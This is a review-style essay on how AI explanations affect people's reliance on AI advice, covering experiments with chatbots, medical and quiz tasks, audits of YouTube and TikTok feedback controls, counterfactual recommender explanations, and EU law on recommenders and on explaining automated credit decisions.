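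In one of the underlying experiments, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. When the task was identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the combination 90%. Across the pooled experiments, too, combinations beat both people and AI when people were better than the AI, and did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI's advice. If so, users who perform worse than the system are the least able to judge an explanation that exposes its errors, even though they need one most.

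Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison, and Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to pay more attention to how people and AI divide the work. But this evidence is limited because the experiments with explanations also differed from those without them in their tasks and participants. Explanations could also have helped in some settings and done harm in others, leaving an average effect near zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect varies in this way but had too few studies to detect it.

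The same researchers have since repeated their analysis for generative AI, such as chatbots, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched the literature, read the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). This newer evidence suggests that the shortfall persists, although the earlier analysis found none overall among studies from 2022 and 2023, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) pointed out.

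This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, and it can't show that the explanations caused the gains. The explanations may simply have made people agree more often with systems that are usually right, as in the invented example of 100 cases. To rule that out, researchers have to count separately how often people follow right advice and wrong advice.

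### Chatbot answers with explanations and sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in the United States. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from an invented chatbot called Theta. Theta got four of the eight right. Its answers came alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. The researchers had prepared the answers with real chatbots, and participants did not learn during the experiment whether an answer was right.

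| Theta's answer came with | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people 11 percentage points more likely to follow right answers, but also 4.6 points more likely to follow wrong ones. Sources also increased agreement with right answers, but they reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10 points. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of that reduction.

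The rates for wrong answers are high partly because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. The wrong answer therefore often seemed more likely. Explanations and sources might have different effects with easier questions or a more accurate chatbot.

Explanations also made people less interested in asking follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65.3% of participants wanted to ask one, compared with 27.6% when it included an explanation. With an explanation, participants' average confidence in their own final answer also rose from 4.92 to 5.47 out of 7. Some users may also mistake a supporting argument for an account of how the system works. In a preliminary study, nine of 16 ChatGPT users took its responses as at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers.

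Only 119 of the 308 participants opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened at least one source, compared with 24.2% if they opened none. Participants chose whether to click, so some of that difference may be because more careful people were more likely to do so. Even when they clicked, people ended up with Theta's wrong answer 63% of the time. The links led to real and mostly accurate pages, whereas invented or irrelevant sources could make a wrong answer look more credible.

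Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Participants followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by accident and in only three questions, so something else about those questions may have made the errors easier to spot. Still, 19 participants said they rejected answers because Theta contradicted itself.

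### Why explanations help or fail

There are three main accounts of such results. Gagan Bansal and colleagues proposed in 2021 that people take an explanation as a general sign of competence. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the benefit, and check it only when doing so takes little effort. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, in *In Search of Verifiability*, argued that an explanation helps only if it lets the user verify the answer.

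Bansal's account explains why Theta's explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. It also fits the film study in which people gave the highest ratings to explanations written without any facts about the viewer or the recommender. But two findings suggest that an explanation's content matters as well as its presence. Contradictions were associated with less agreement in Kim's experiment, and doctors choosing insulin doses benefited less from explanations that had been shuffled.

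Contradictions may have helped more readily than links because they take less effort to check. Anyone who reads that 213 million is more than two thirds of 430 million can reject the claim without looking anything up. Participants who opened a source spent about two minutes on the question instead of one, and most didn't open any. But an explanation can be easy to read and still not help much. Heat maps take only a glance, and they did little to protect doctors from biased models. Extra effort isn't enough either, since the drug experts took much longer with lists of neighbours than with a score alone but were no more accurate.

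Fok and Weld's account covers both failures. A heat map doesn't let a doctor confirm that the patient has pneumonia, whereas a route drawn through a maze is easy to verify because you can trace it to see whether it reaches the exit. But their account doesn't explain why an explanation that can't be verified would increase overreliance instead of having no effect, or why people missed most of the false film paths when anyone could have looked up the links.

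The accounts are compatible. An explanation's content limits what users can check, and the effort of checking affects whether they try. Users who don't try may still take a fluent explanation as a sign of competence. If that is right, explanations should reduce overreliance mainly when users can see everything they need for the check in a form they can use.

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) would rather have experts test and certify complex systems than explain them to users. They compare such systems to paracetamol, which doctors use safely although nobody fully understands how it works. Certification can show that a system is reliable in general, but a doctor who doubts a recommendation also needs to know whether it is wrong for this patient.

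### Logic questions and visual puzzles

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports opposite results for two kinds of problem. In one experiment, 27 students solved puzzles by working out the missing picture in a grid of shapes. They answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing either a written explanation or a heat map.

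| | Alone | With the AI's answer | With the explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Participants were more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but no more confident. The explanation made them more confident without improving their accuracy, so a survey of their confidence would have made it look like a success. The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a small effect on accuracy, but a second puzzle experiment, with 100 students, also found no benefit from explanations.

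The results were very different for 80 students who answered logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. Each saw ten answers from ChatGPT, six right and four wrong, in one of four formats:

| The AI's answer came with | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| A probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
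| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

ChatGPT's explanations helped people accept right answers and correct wrong ones. Students who saw them were the only group to score above 60%, which is what they would have scored by accepting every answer. This is one of the clearest signs that explanations can help people tell right answers from wrong ones, as well as make them more likely to agree. It also counts against the view that explanations only make the system seem competent.

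LSAT questions fit the idea of verification well because each contains all the information needed to answer it. A reader can compare each step of a written argument with the text and find any step that doesn't follow, but can't work out Brazil's population that way. In a visual puzzle, the reader has to translate the words back into shapes, which Cohen and colleagues suggest may take too much effort.

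However, the experiments used different AI models and different students, so the type of task may not be the only reason for the contrast. Each LSAT group had just 20 people, and nobody measured how well they reasoned without help. The article gives the same test statistics for final accuracy and for corrected errors, so one set is probably a copying mistake. Even with the best explanations, students left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

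### Explanations that cite evidence

If verification matters, explanations that point to specific evidence should work better than general ones. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports a result consistent with this from a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. For one type of question, each team agreed on an answer, saw two AI teammates' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often.

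The players could check such an explanation immediately, because the clues were in the question they had just heard. In one round, the team first agreed with an AI that was 95% confident, then switched to the correct answer of a second AI that was only 80% confident, because the second AI's explanation cited the text of the question.

But the 12% figure is a correlation, because nobody randomly assigned explanations with and without clues. A system that can cite the right clue may also be more likely to know the answer. In recordings of teams revising an answer with AI help, the teams gave explanations as their reason only 4.4% of the time, compared with 54.8% for agreement between the AIs and 35.0% for the players' own knowledge.

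Gor and colleagues also compared the features of the explanations that teams chose with the features of those that gave right answers. Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were among the best signs of a right answer, but quotation marks and wording that resembled the question influenced players more. Only the use of evidence was among the top six features for both players' choices and right answers. A designer could therefore gain players' trust by making explanations look well supported, for instance by adding quotations, without giving players a better reason to trust them.

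### Telling users about a model's limits

Another option is to warn people before they start. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK saw 15 predictions about whether a skin mark was cancerous, each with a cancer score, a reliability score and a heat map. Each person first received one of five introductions. One contained no examples, and three contained examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both. The fifth also showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the prediction.

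The researchers measured calibration as the gap between people's ratings and the model's performance. The warning changed ratings of individual predictions compared with the introduction without examples, but its effect on calibration depended on how the researchers measured performance. It had no reliable effect on trust in the system as a whole. People who received the warning did not differ clearly from those who saw the same kinds of examples without it, so the warning itself may have contributed little.

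Participants did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases either. This is not very surprising, because they never found out which predictions were right. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the particular cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The cases explained about 31% of the variation in calibration of trust in individual predictions, and the introduction about 3%. But much of that gap comes from how calibration was measured. The model's actual performance differed between sets of cases, so two people who gave identical ratings could get very different calibration scores. The cases explained 6.4% of the variation in the ratings themselves, and the introduction 5.4%.

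### Explanations that depend on the user's trust

A system could also change what it shows according to how much the user trusts it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked laypeople to answer science questions and doctors to diagnose written cases. Each participant completed 30 questions or cases in a row. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their answer. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

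Doctors' trust in the AI predicted both accepting its wrong diagnoses and rejecting its correct ones. When doctors initially disagreed with a wrong diagnosis from the AI, they switched to it 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When they initially disagreed with a correct one, they rejected it 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers then showed reasons for the AI's answer only when trust was below 5, and reasons why it might be wrong only when trust was above 8. In a test with a real language model, this helped in both situations:

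| | No change | Explanations adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust: right answers rejected | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| High trust: wrong answers accepted | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct final answers at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Always showing supporting reasons did not bring similar gains and made doctors less accurate. An explanation that helps a sceptic can therefore harm someone who already trusts the system too much.

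These results come from groups of only 20 to 30 people. An explanation can also change a person's trust for the rest of the session, so when the groups are compared at moments of low trust, one group's moments may involve different people and harder questions than the other's. The method needs to know how much a person trusts the system at every step, but the best of five attempts to estimate this from people's behaviour had a correlation of only 0.51 with their own ratings. Most workplaces also can't tell users the correct answer seconds after each decision, as the experiment did. High trust can also be appropriate when a system is very accurate.

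### Making people think first

Designers can make it harder for users to accept advice without thinking, instead of changing the explanation. For example, they might ask users to answer before they see the advice, or make them wait before they can accept it. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, designs of this kind reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did.

Srinivasan and Thomason tested a short delay with the science questions. When trust was high, people had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer before they could respond. They accepted fewer wrong answers, although the delay gave them no new information. In a different delay, people with low trust saw a message that the AI was thinking, although it was doing no extra work. This delay did not help them.

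Such designs have drawbacks. In Buçinca's experiment, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and the benefits went mainly to people who enjoy demanding thinking. A company that chose its design by user satisfaction would probably reject the one that best reduces overreliance. The delays these designs cause also add up for a nurse who handles dozens of doses in a shift.

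Answering first doesn't eliminate overreliance either. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment all committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, but those with high trust still switched to a wrong one about a quarter of the time.

Answering before seeing the AI's answer may also make people stick to their first answer. In Cohen's puzzle experiment, students who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 81.8% of the time when they had little confidence in their own, but only 35.9% of the time when they were very confident. The quiz teams usually accepted a correct answer from an AI when their own was wrong. But in 31 cases where one AI repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the teams missed the right answer 64.5% of the time. Everyone in both studies answered first, so the studies can't show how much of the reluctance to switch came from having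 to commit to an answer.

Thinking first is therefore most useful where people accept too much bad advice. The participants in the used-car experiment rejected too much good advice, so making them more attached to their own judgement could have lowered their accuracy.

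## Recommender feeds: can users change what they are shown?

In most of the experiments so far, the test ended once a person had accepted or rejected a piece of advice. A video feed keeps making recommendations, so it also matters whether rejecting one changes the next. YouTube, TikTok and Instagram offer buttons for rejecting recommendations, and outsiders can test them without seeing the companies' code by pressing a button and counting what appears afterwards.

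### Two audits of YouTube's buttons

The best-known test is the 2022 *Quantitative study* by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. Between December 2021 and June 2022, 22,722 people took part, and 6,147 of them rejected at least one video.

The extension randomly assigned volunteers to groups. In four groups, the new button sent YouTube one of the platform's own feedback signals: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or an instruction to remove the video from the watch history. In the control group, the button sent nothing. Mozilla needed this group to estimate what would have happened without the feedback, because recommendations change anyway. Someone who rejects a war video in March may see fewer of them in May because news coverage has shifted to other topics.

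Mozilla then paired each rejected video with the videos that YouTube recommended later. Research assistants judged 44,434 of these pairs and labelled a recommendation "bad" if it was too similar to the rejected video. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of the bad recommendations that an equally active control group would have received. The other three buttons prevented a smaller share.

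Preventing 43% of unwanted recommendations is a real effect, but users can easily miss it because they see only the unwanted videos that get through. According to DataEthics.eu's *Investigation shows that YouTube's user controls are ineffective*, 39.3% of the people Mozilla surveyed felt that the buttons change nothing. Mozilla concluded that they are right, despite the 43% reduction.

Unwanted videos were also fairly rare to begin with. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* estimates that about 2.3% of the control group's later recommendations resembled a rejected video. A 43% cut would reduce that from 23 in 1,000 recommendations to about 13. This calculation is rough because the 43% comes from pairs that Mozilla selected partly for their predicted similarity. Mozilla also counted every similar video as bad, even if the person had rejected one talk-show clip and then watched three others, which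 would give YouTube a reason to recommend more.

Even the most specific instruction, "Don't recommend channel", did not always work. After people used it, 0.1% of later recommendations still came from the rejected video's channel, compared with 0.4% in the control group.

A second audit reached a very different conclusion about one of the buttons. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) had simulated users each watch 40 videos on one of four political or religious topics in August 2022. They then spent 40 rounds trying to get rid of the topic, each using a single method. The table compares the two audits.

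| Button | Mozilla: bad recommendations prevented | Liu and colleagues: fall in the topic's share of the homepage |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

The audits probably got different results because they measured different things. YouTube is unlikely to have transformed its "Not interested" button between June and August. Mozilla measured what happened after real people rejected a video and kept using YouTube as they liked. The simulated users, more persistent than most people, pressed the button every time the topic reappeared on the homepage and watched nothing else in the meantime.

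In both audits, feedback worked better on the homepage than beside a video that was already playing. Mozilla found weaker effects beside the video, and Liu and colleagues found no significant effect there from any method. The simulated audit was small, with five accounts for each combination of topic and method and ten homepage recommendations from each, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Liu and colleagues also surveyed American adults who used YouTube. About 44% did not know that the "Not interested" button existed, and 65% did not know about "Don't recommend channel". People who had used the buttons rated "Don't recommend channel" as more effective (4.10 out of 5, against 3.42 for "Not interested"). As Liu and colleagues point out, this contradicts their audit. But it matches Mozilla's, so the users may have been right about how the buttons work in ordinary use.

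People give more feedback when it is easier to give. Mozilla found that volunteers who had its one-click button gave feedback more than twice as often as those who had only YouTube's own menus. This comparison excludes the heaviest users of the buttons.

### TikTok accounts with identical histories

TikTok's feed relies heavily on what people watch and for how long. This makes it harder to audit, because two accounts with slightly different histories may be shown different videos for reasons unrelated to the button under test. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, solved this by cloning accounts. They recorded the messages that the app sent to TikTok while one account watched videos, then replayed them from new accounts. TikTok treated the new accounts as if they had watched the same videos, and the researchers could then make each clone behave differently.

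In the first test, the original account had watched every cooking video it was offered. Over the next 200 videos, the clones' feeds changed as follows:

| What the clone did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in its feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Marked them "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The last figure did not differ significantly from that of an account with no interest in cooking. The button therefore works, at least when somebody uses it every time. However, it is hard to find, because users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger down on the video.

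Kaplan and colleagues then ran 15 longer tests on cooking, fitness and sports betting. After 200 videos of showing disinterest, some cloned accounts started watching the topic again while others continued to reject it. The researchers counted a relapse if the accounts that resumed watching received significantly more of the topic than those that kept rejecting it. Among accounts that had only skipped videos, cooking returned in all five runs, fitness in four and betting in two. Relapses were less common after "Not Interested", occurring in two of five runs for cooking and two for fitness.

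A relapse is not necessarily a fault, since a person who gives up cooking videos and then starts watching them again may well want more. But the same response could harm somebody trying to stop gambling, because one evening of watching gambling videos would count as evidence of renewed interest. This person needs a rule that stays in place until they remove it, whereas "Not Interested" seems to work as one signal among many. The clones' results exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the clones went back to watching every video on the topic that TikTok offered.

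Companies have since begun to offer controls that people use by writing in plain language. In November 2025 YouTube announced a test of a custom feed that people steer by typing what they want to see. The following month Instagram launched "Your Algorithm", first in the United States. It lists the topics Instagram has inferred from a person's activity and lets them type in others they want to see more or less of. In 2026 Threads, owned by the same company, introduced a feature that lets people change their feed for three days by writing a post that begins "Dear Algo".

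These controls let people make requests that no button covers, and Instagram's list also lets them find and remove a wrong inference. But a feed can still give more weight to hours of contrary viewing than to a clear request. A good way to test this would be to compare two cloned accounts with identical behaviour, except for a request typed into one of them.

### PRINCE: the fewest actions behind a recommendation

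Unlike a list of topics, a counterfactual explanation shows Ana which of her past actions led to a particular recommendation. It describes a change that would have produced a different result. For recommenders, *PRINCE* (Ghazimatin, Balalau and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the smallest set of a user's own actions whose removal would put a different item first.

Suppose three past actions, A, B and C, contribute to the scores of two items:

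| Past action | Adds to X | Adds to Y | X's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.07 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.03 |
| Total | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

X ranks first with a score of 0.30, and Y has 0.22. Without A, X falls to 0.12 and Y to 0.20, so Y ranks first. Removing B or C instead would widen X's lead. The explanation is therefore "You are seeing X because you did A. Otherwise you would have seen Y."

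PRINCE measures an action's effect on the gap between the two items' scores, which can differ greatly from its effect on X's score alone. If a fourth action added 0.20 to both scores, it would be the largest contributor to X's score, but removing it would not change X's lead.

The method works with a recommender that sends an imaginary walker through a graph of users, items, reviews and categories. The walker starts at Ana, follows links at random and regularly jumps back to her. An item's score is the share of time the walker spends there. Deleting one of Ana's actions changes all the scores, because the walker then takes her remaining links more often. Recalculating the scores for every possible set of deletions would take more than a billion recalculations for 30 actions.

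Ghazimatin and colleagues proved that this is unnecessary. If the contributions come from walks that never pass through Ana again, a deletion multiplies the scores of X and Y by the same factor. In the example, 0.12 and 0.20 correctly show that Y is ahead, although they are not the new scores. PRINCE can therefore sort the actions by how much each favours X over Y, and remove them from the top until X's total advantage falls below zero. It repeats this for each possible replacement and keeps the shortest list of removed actions.

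In a sample of Amazon data, with replacement items drawn from each user's top five recommendations, the explanations contained 3.4 actions on average. A method that instead removed the largest contributors to the recommended item needed 4.6. In a sample from the book site Goodreads, the averages were 1.7 and 2.2.

The explanation is faithful for this recommender, since deleting the listed actions would change the top recommendation. It also lists only the user's own actions, whereas path explanations can reveal what other people bought. But the new recommendation may not be better. In one Amazon example, PRINCE traced a recommended baby stroller to a high rating for a storage unit. Without that rating, the top recommendation would have been a device for streaming video to a television. That helps somebody who doesn't want a stroller, but not a parent looking for a better one.

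Crowdworkers who imagined receiving the recommendations rated the usefulness of PRINCE's explanations at 1.91 out of 3, compared with 1.78 for path explanations. In a separate survey of 500 workers, 70% found explanations based on their own actions more useful. No participant in either study deleted an action and saw the recommendations that followed.

### Explaining a whole list

People usually see a list of recommendations and may object to several at once. In *From Top-1 to Top-K*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) reran eleven counterfactual methods under the same conditions. For a single item, a method succeeded if its proposed changes pushed the item out of the top three or top five. For a whole list, it had to find one set of changes that would push out every item, and the researchers measured the share it displaced.

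These results are for the top three on a large collection of film ratings. The recommender used matrix factorisation, a common technique that represents each user and film as a list of numbers.

| Method | Success with single films | Past choices removed | Share of the whole list displaced | Past choices removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRINCE | 14% | 10.3 | Not possible | – |
| ACCENT | 18% | 1.0 | Not possible | – |
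| LXR | 81% | 11.2 | 79% | 16.4 |

PRINCE's success rate ranged from 11% to 26% across three collections and both list lengths. The proof applies to recommenders that use random walks, so these results do not contradict it. The test was also harder, because an item that drops from first place to second is still in the top three. A guarantee for one recommender may therefore be of little use for another.

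LXR trains a separate model to find which past choices affect recommendations, and it explained whole lists almost as well as single films. But a viewer who wanted a new top three would have to delete about 16 films from their history. In Amazon data, where people had far fewer past choices, two deletions displaced 77% of the list.

Some methods for graph-based recommenders were even more effective, but no user could act on their explanations. C2Explainer displaced 98% of the top three films by changing about 222,000 links in a graph of 575,000. Nearly all of the changed links would have been other people's choices. UNR-Explainer changed about one link on average and displaced 16%.

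Nguyen and colleagues kept each recommender fixed while they changed its input. A real service retrains its recommender regularly, so a deletion that works today may have a different effect next week. The benchmark also gives credit for any change to the list, even one that makes it worse.

### ELIXIR: correcting the reason

Deleting a film from a viewing history is a crude correction when the viewer liked it. *ELIXIR* (Ghazimatin and Saha Roy, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who is recommended *Fight Club* because she liked three other films: *Seven Years in Tibet*, which also stars Brad Pitt; *The Prestige*, which also has a surprise ending; and *Pulp Fiction*, which is also violent. Alice loves Brad Pitt and surprise endings but hates violence, and she enjoyed *Pulp Fiction* despite it. Marking *Fight Club* as disliked would not convey any of this.

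ELIXIR asks her whether she likes what the recommended film has in common with each of the three. She can approve of the first two similarities and reject the third without having to say what they are. The system then changes her recommendations in four steps:

1. It records each answer as +1 or −1 for that pair of films.
2. It spreads the answer to pairs of similar films, because Alice will only ever rate a tiny fraction of all pairs.
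3. It learns a personal adjustment that it adds to the numbers describing every film, so that pairs she approved of become more alike and pairs she rejected become less alike.
4. It runs the recommender again with the new similarities.

Suppose two numbers describe each film, one for surprise and one for violence. *Fight Club* is (1, 1) and *Pulp Fiction* is (0, 1). Their similarity, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, is 0.71. If Alice's adjustment subtracts 0.5 from every film's violence number, they become (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5), and the similarity falls to 0.45. *Pulp Fiction* then has much less influence on whether she is recommended *Fight Club* or films like it. The real system uses 20 numbers, none of which has a label such as "violence".

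Ghazimatin and Saha Roy tested ELIXIR with 25 computer science students. Each student named 50 films they liked, then rated 30 recommendations. Each also rated 150 pairs that matched a recommendation with a film from its explanation, and 150 that matched it with one of the least similar films in their history. Finally, the students rated new recommendations to test the feedback. The table shows how many of the top five recommendations they liked.

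| Feedback the recommender used | Liked films in the top five |
|---|---|
| 30 single films | 36.8% |
| 30 explanation pairs | 59.2% |
| 150 explanation pairs | 51.2% |
| 150 dissimilar pairs | 50.4% |
| Single films and 150 explanation pairs | 54.4% |
| Single films and 150 dissimilar pairs | 48.8% |

When users gave feedback on pairs, about three in five recommended films were good, compared with fewer than two in five when they gave the same number of ratings on single films. The study also found a large improvement for books. Unlike most research on explanations, it measured how users' corrections affected the next set of recommendations.

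Pairs with dissimilar films worked almost as well (50.4% against 51.2%), which suggests that much of the benefit came from asking people about similarities at all, rather than from the explanations themselves. Ghazimatin and Saha Roy consider the explanations essential and point to the larger gap in the last two rows, but they report no significance test for that comparison. Single-film feedback was also at a disadvantage, because this recommender could learn from the films students liked but discarded the ones they disliked.

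The film ratings alone took each student about ten hours. The best result in the table needed only 30 pairs, so a real service could ask for far fewer ratings than the students gave. The study measured whether recommendations improved overall, but not whether someone who rejected violence received less violent films, which would be a more direct test of control.

### Feeling in control

ELIXIR's explanations give the user something to correct. By contrast, a note such as "Because you watched *Mother's Day*" may be true but leave Ana with nothing to do if she dislikes the connection. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of the "Why you see this" notes on Facebook and TikTok. The notes list broad categories of data but don't show how much each one mattered or how changing the settings would alter the feed.

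Wu and colleagues designed a mock-up of TikTok with sliders for five kinds of data, including search history, age and location, and friends' activity. An icon on each video shows which kind contributed most to the recommendation. If Ana turned up the slider for her search history, she should see its icon on more videos. In interviews, 19 people said such features would help them understand and influence their recommendations. The sliders were not connected to a working recommender, so the interviews can show only what people would like.

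Having settings such as sliders can make people more satisfied with their feed, whether or not the settings work. Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues showed this in *The Illusion of Control* (2018), using an experimental social media feed with settings that either worked or acted at random. When the feed did not behave as people expected, they often blamed themselves, even when the settings were random.

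Nobody noticed because a person who asks for fewer posts about politics doesn't know how many there would have been otherwise, and a random feed will sometimes contain fewer by chance. The Mozilla volunteers also couldn't see what they would have been shown otherwise, so a button can prevent two fifths of unwanted videos and still seem useless to the person pressing it. People can therefore feel that they have more or less control than they actually do.

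Companies could make the effect of a change visible by showing the feed before and after it side by side. Users would still have to trust that the comparison was genuine. Outside audits with control groups avoid that problem, but they are slow, and a platform can change its recommender before the results appear.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, gives users some rights over recommenders. Under Article 27, online platforms must explain in plain language in their terms and conditions the main factors that determine what people see, and why some matter more than others. They must also describe any options for changing those factors. If a platform offers several versions of a feed, people must be able to switch between them easily from where the recommendations appear. Small companies are exempt from these rules.

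Under Article 38, the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling. Profiling is the automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests or behaviour. A chronological feed of posts is one way to comply.

These duties are narrow. Article 27 requires a general description of the system, so Ana can learn that viewing time matters but not which video led to today's recommendation. People refused credit by an automated system have stronger rights to an explanation. Article 38 lets Ana leave the personalised feed, but to keep it without the gambling videos, she still depends on buttons like "Not Interested".

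Apps also have to keep the feed a user chooses. Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling, but users had trouble finding it, and the apps returned to the profiled feed when users closed them or moved to another section. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, sued their owner, Meta, over this. On 2 October 2025, a judge in Amsterdam ruled for Bits of Freedom in summary proceedings, a fast procedure that leads to a provisional decision.

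The judge held that a choice that does not persist conflicts with the Act's aim of giving people real control over the information they see. Meta had two weeks to make the option easy for Dutch users to reach and to keep their choice when they reopened the app. The penalty for failing was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

Users can check this kind of control by seeing which feed opens when they start the app, but they cannot check in the same way how much weight a platform gives to a button or a typed request. Meta said it would appeal, and argued that the European Commission, not national courts, should deal with such questions.

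## A refused phone contract: the legal right to an explanation

The Digital Services Act only requires platforms to describe their recommenders in general terms, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, lets a person refused credit by a computer ask how it treated their own case. Lawyers long disagreed about how much explanation this right required. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of the disagreement in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month.

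### Refused despite a good score

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, identified in the judgment as CK, because an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she could not afford the contract. When CK asked how the check had reached this result, the agency sent her a score and said it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic facts about her. But this information suggested that her credit was very good, so it could hardly explain the refusal.

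The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK a proper explanation. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that its method was a trade secret, and lost in 2019. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce that decision, then concluded that CK had already been told enough, although the agency had given her no new information. CK challenged that conclusion in court.

The Vienna Administrative Court, which heard CK's case, asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's list included the data about CK, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice whether EU law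 required this much disclosure.

### What the Court required

Articles 22 and 15(1)(h) of the GDPR mattered most. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions include cases where a contract requires such a decision or the person has consented to it. In those two cases, the company must let the person ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

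The credit agency owed CK this information, even though the phone company had refused her, because its score counted as a decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. Otherwise, the agency in CK's case could have said that it had decided nothing, and the phone company could have said that it did not know how the score worked.

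In CK's case, the Court of Justice reasoned that people cannot contest a decision they don't understand, so it read Article 15 as giving them a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The word "actually" makes this close to a legal requirement for faithfulness. The agency could not satisfy it by citing equal weights if something else had produced the refusal. It had to explain how it reached the real result and why that result differed from the one it had sent her.

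The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation meets this standard. Either could describe the calculation faithfully and still leave most applicants unable to respond. A company must tell people which of their data it used and how, even if its system is complex.

The Court suggested that a national court could find it sufficient for the company to say how much the result would have changed with different data. This resembles the counterfactual explanations that PRINCE gives for recommendations. The Court offered this method as an option, so companies can choose another if it is equally clear.

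The Court of Justice gave CK less help with checking whether an explanation is true. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for a person to confirm that the decision rested on it. The Court of Justice pointed to a separate right to check that one's personal data are correct, but it did not adopt the expert's list or require companies to provide the means of checking the calculation. CK could tell that something was wrong because her explanation contradicted the refusal, but an applicant who receives a false explanation that fits the result would not have that clue.

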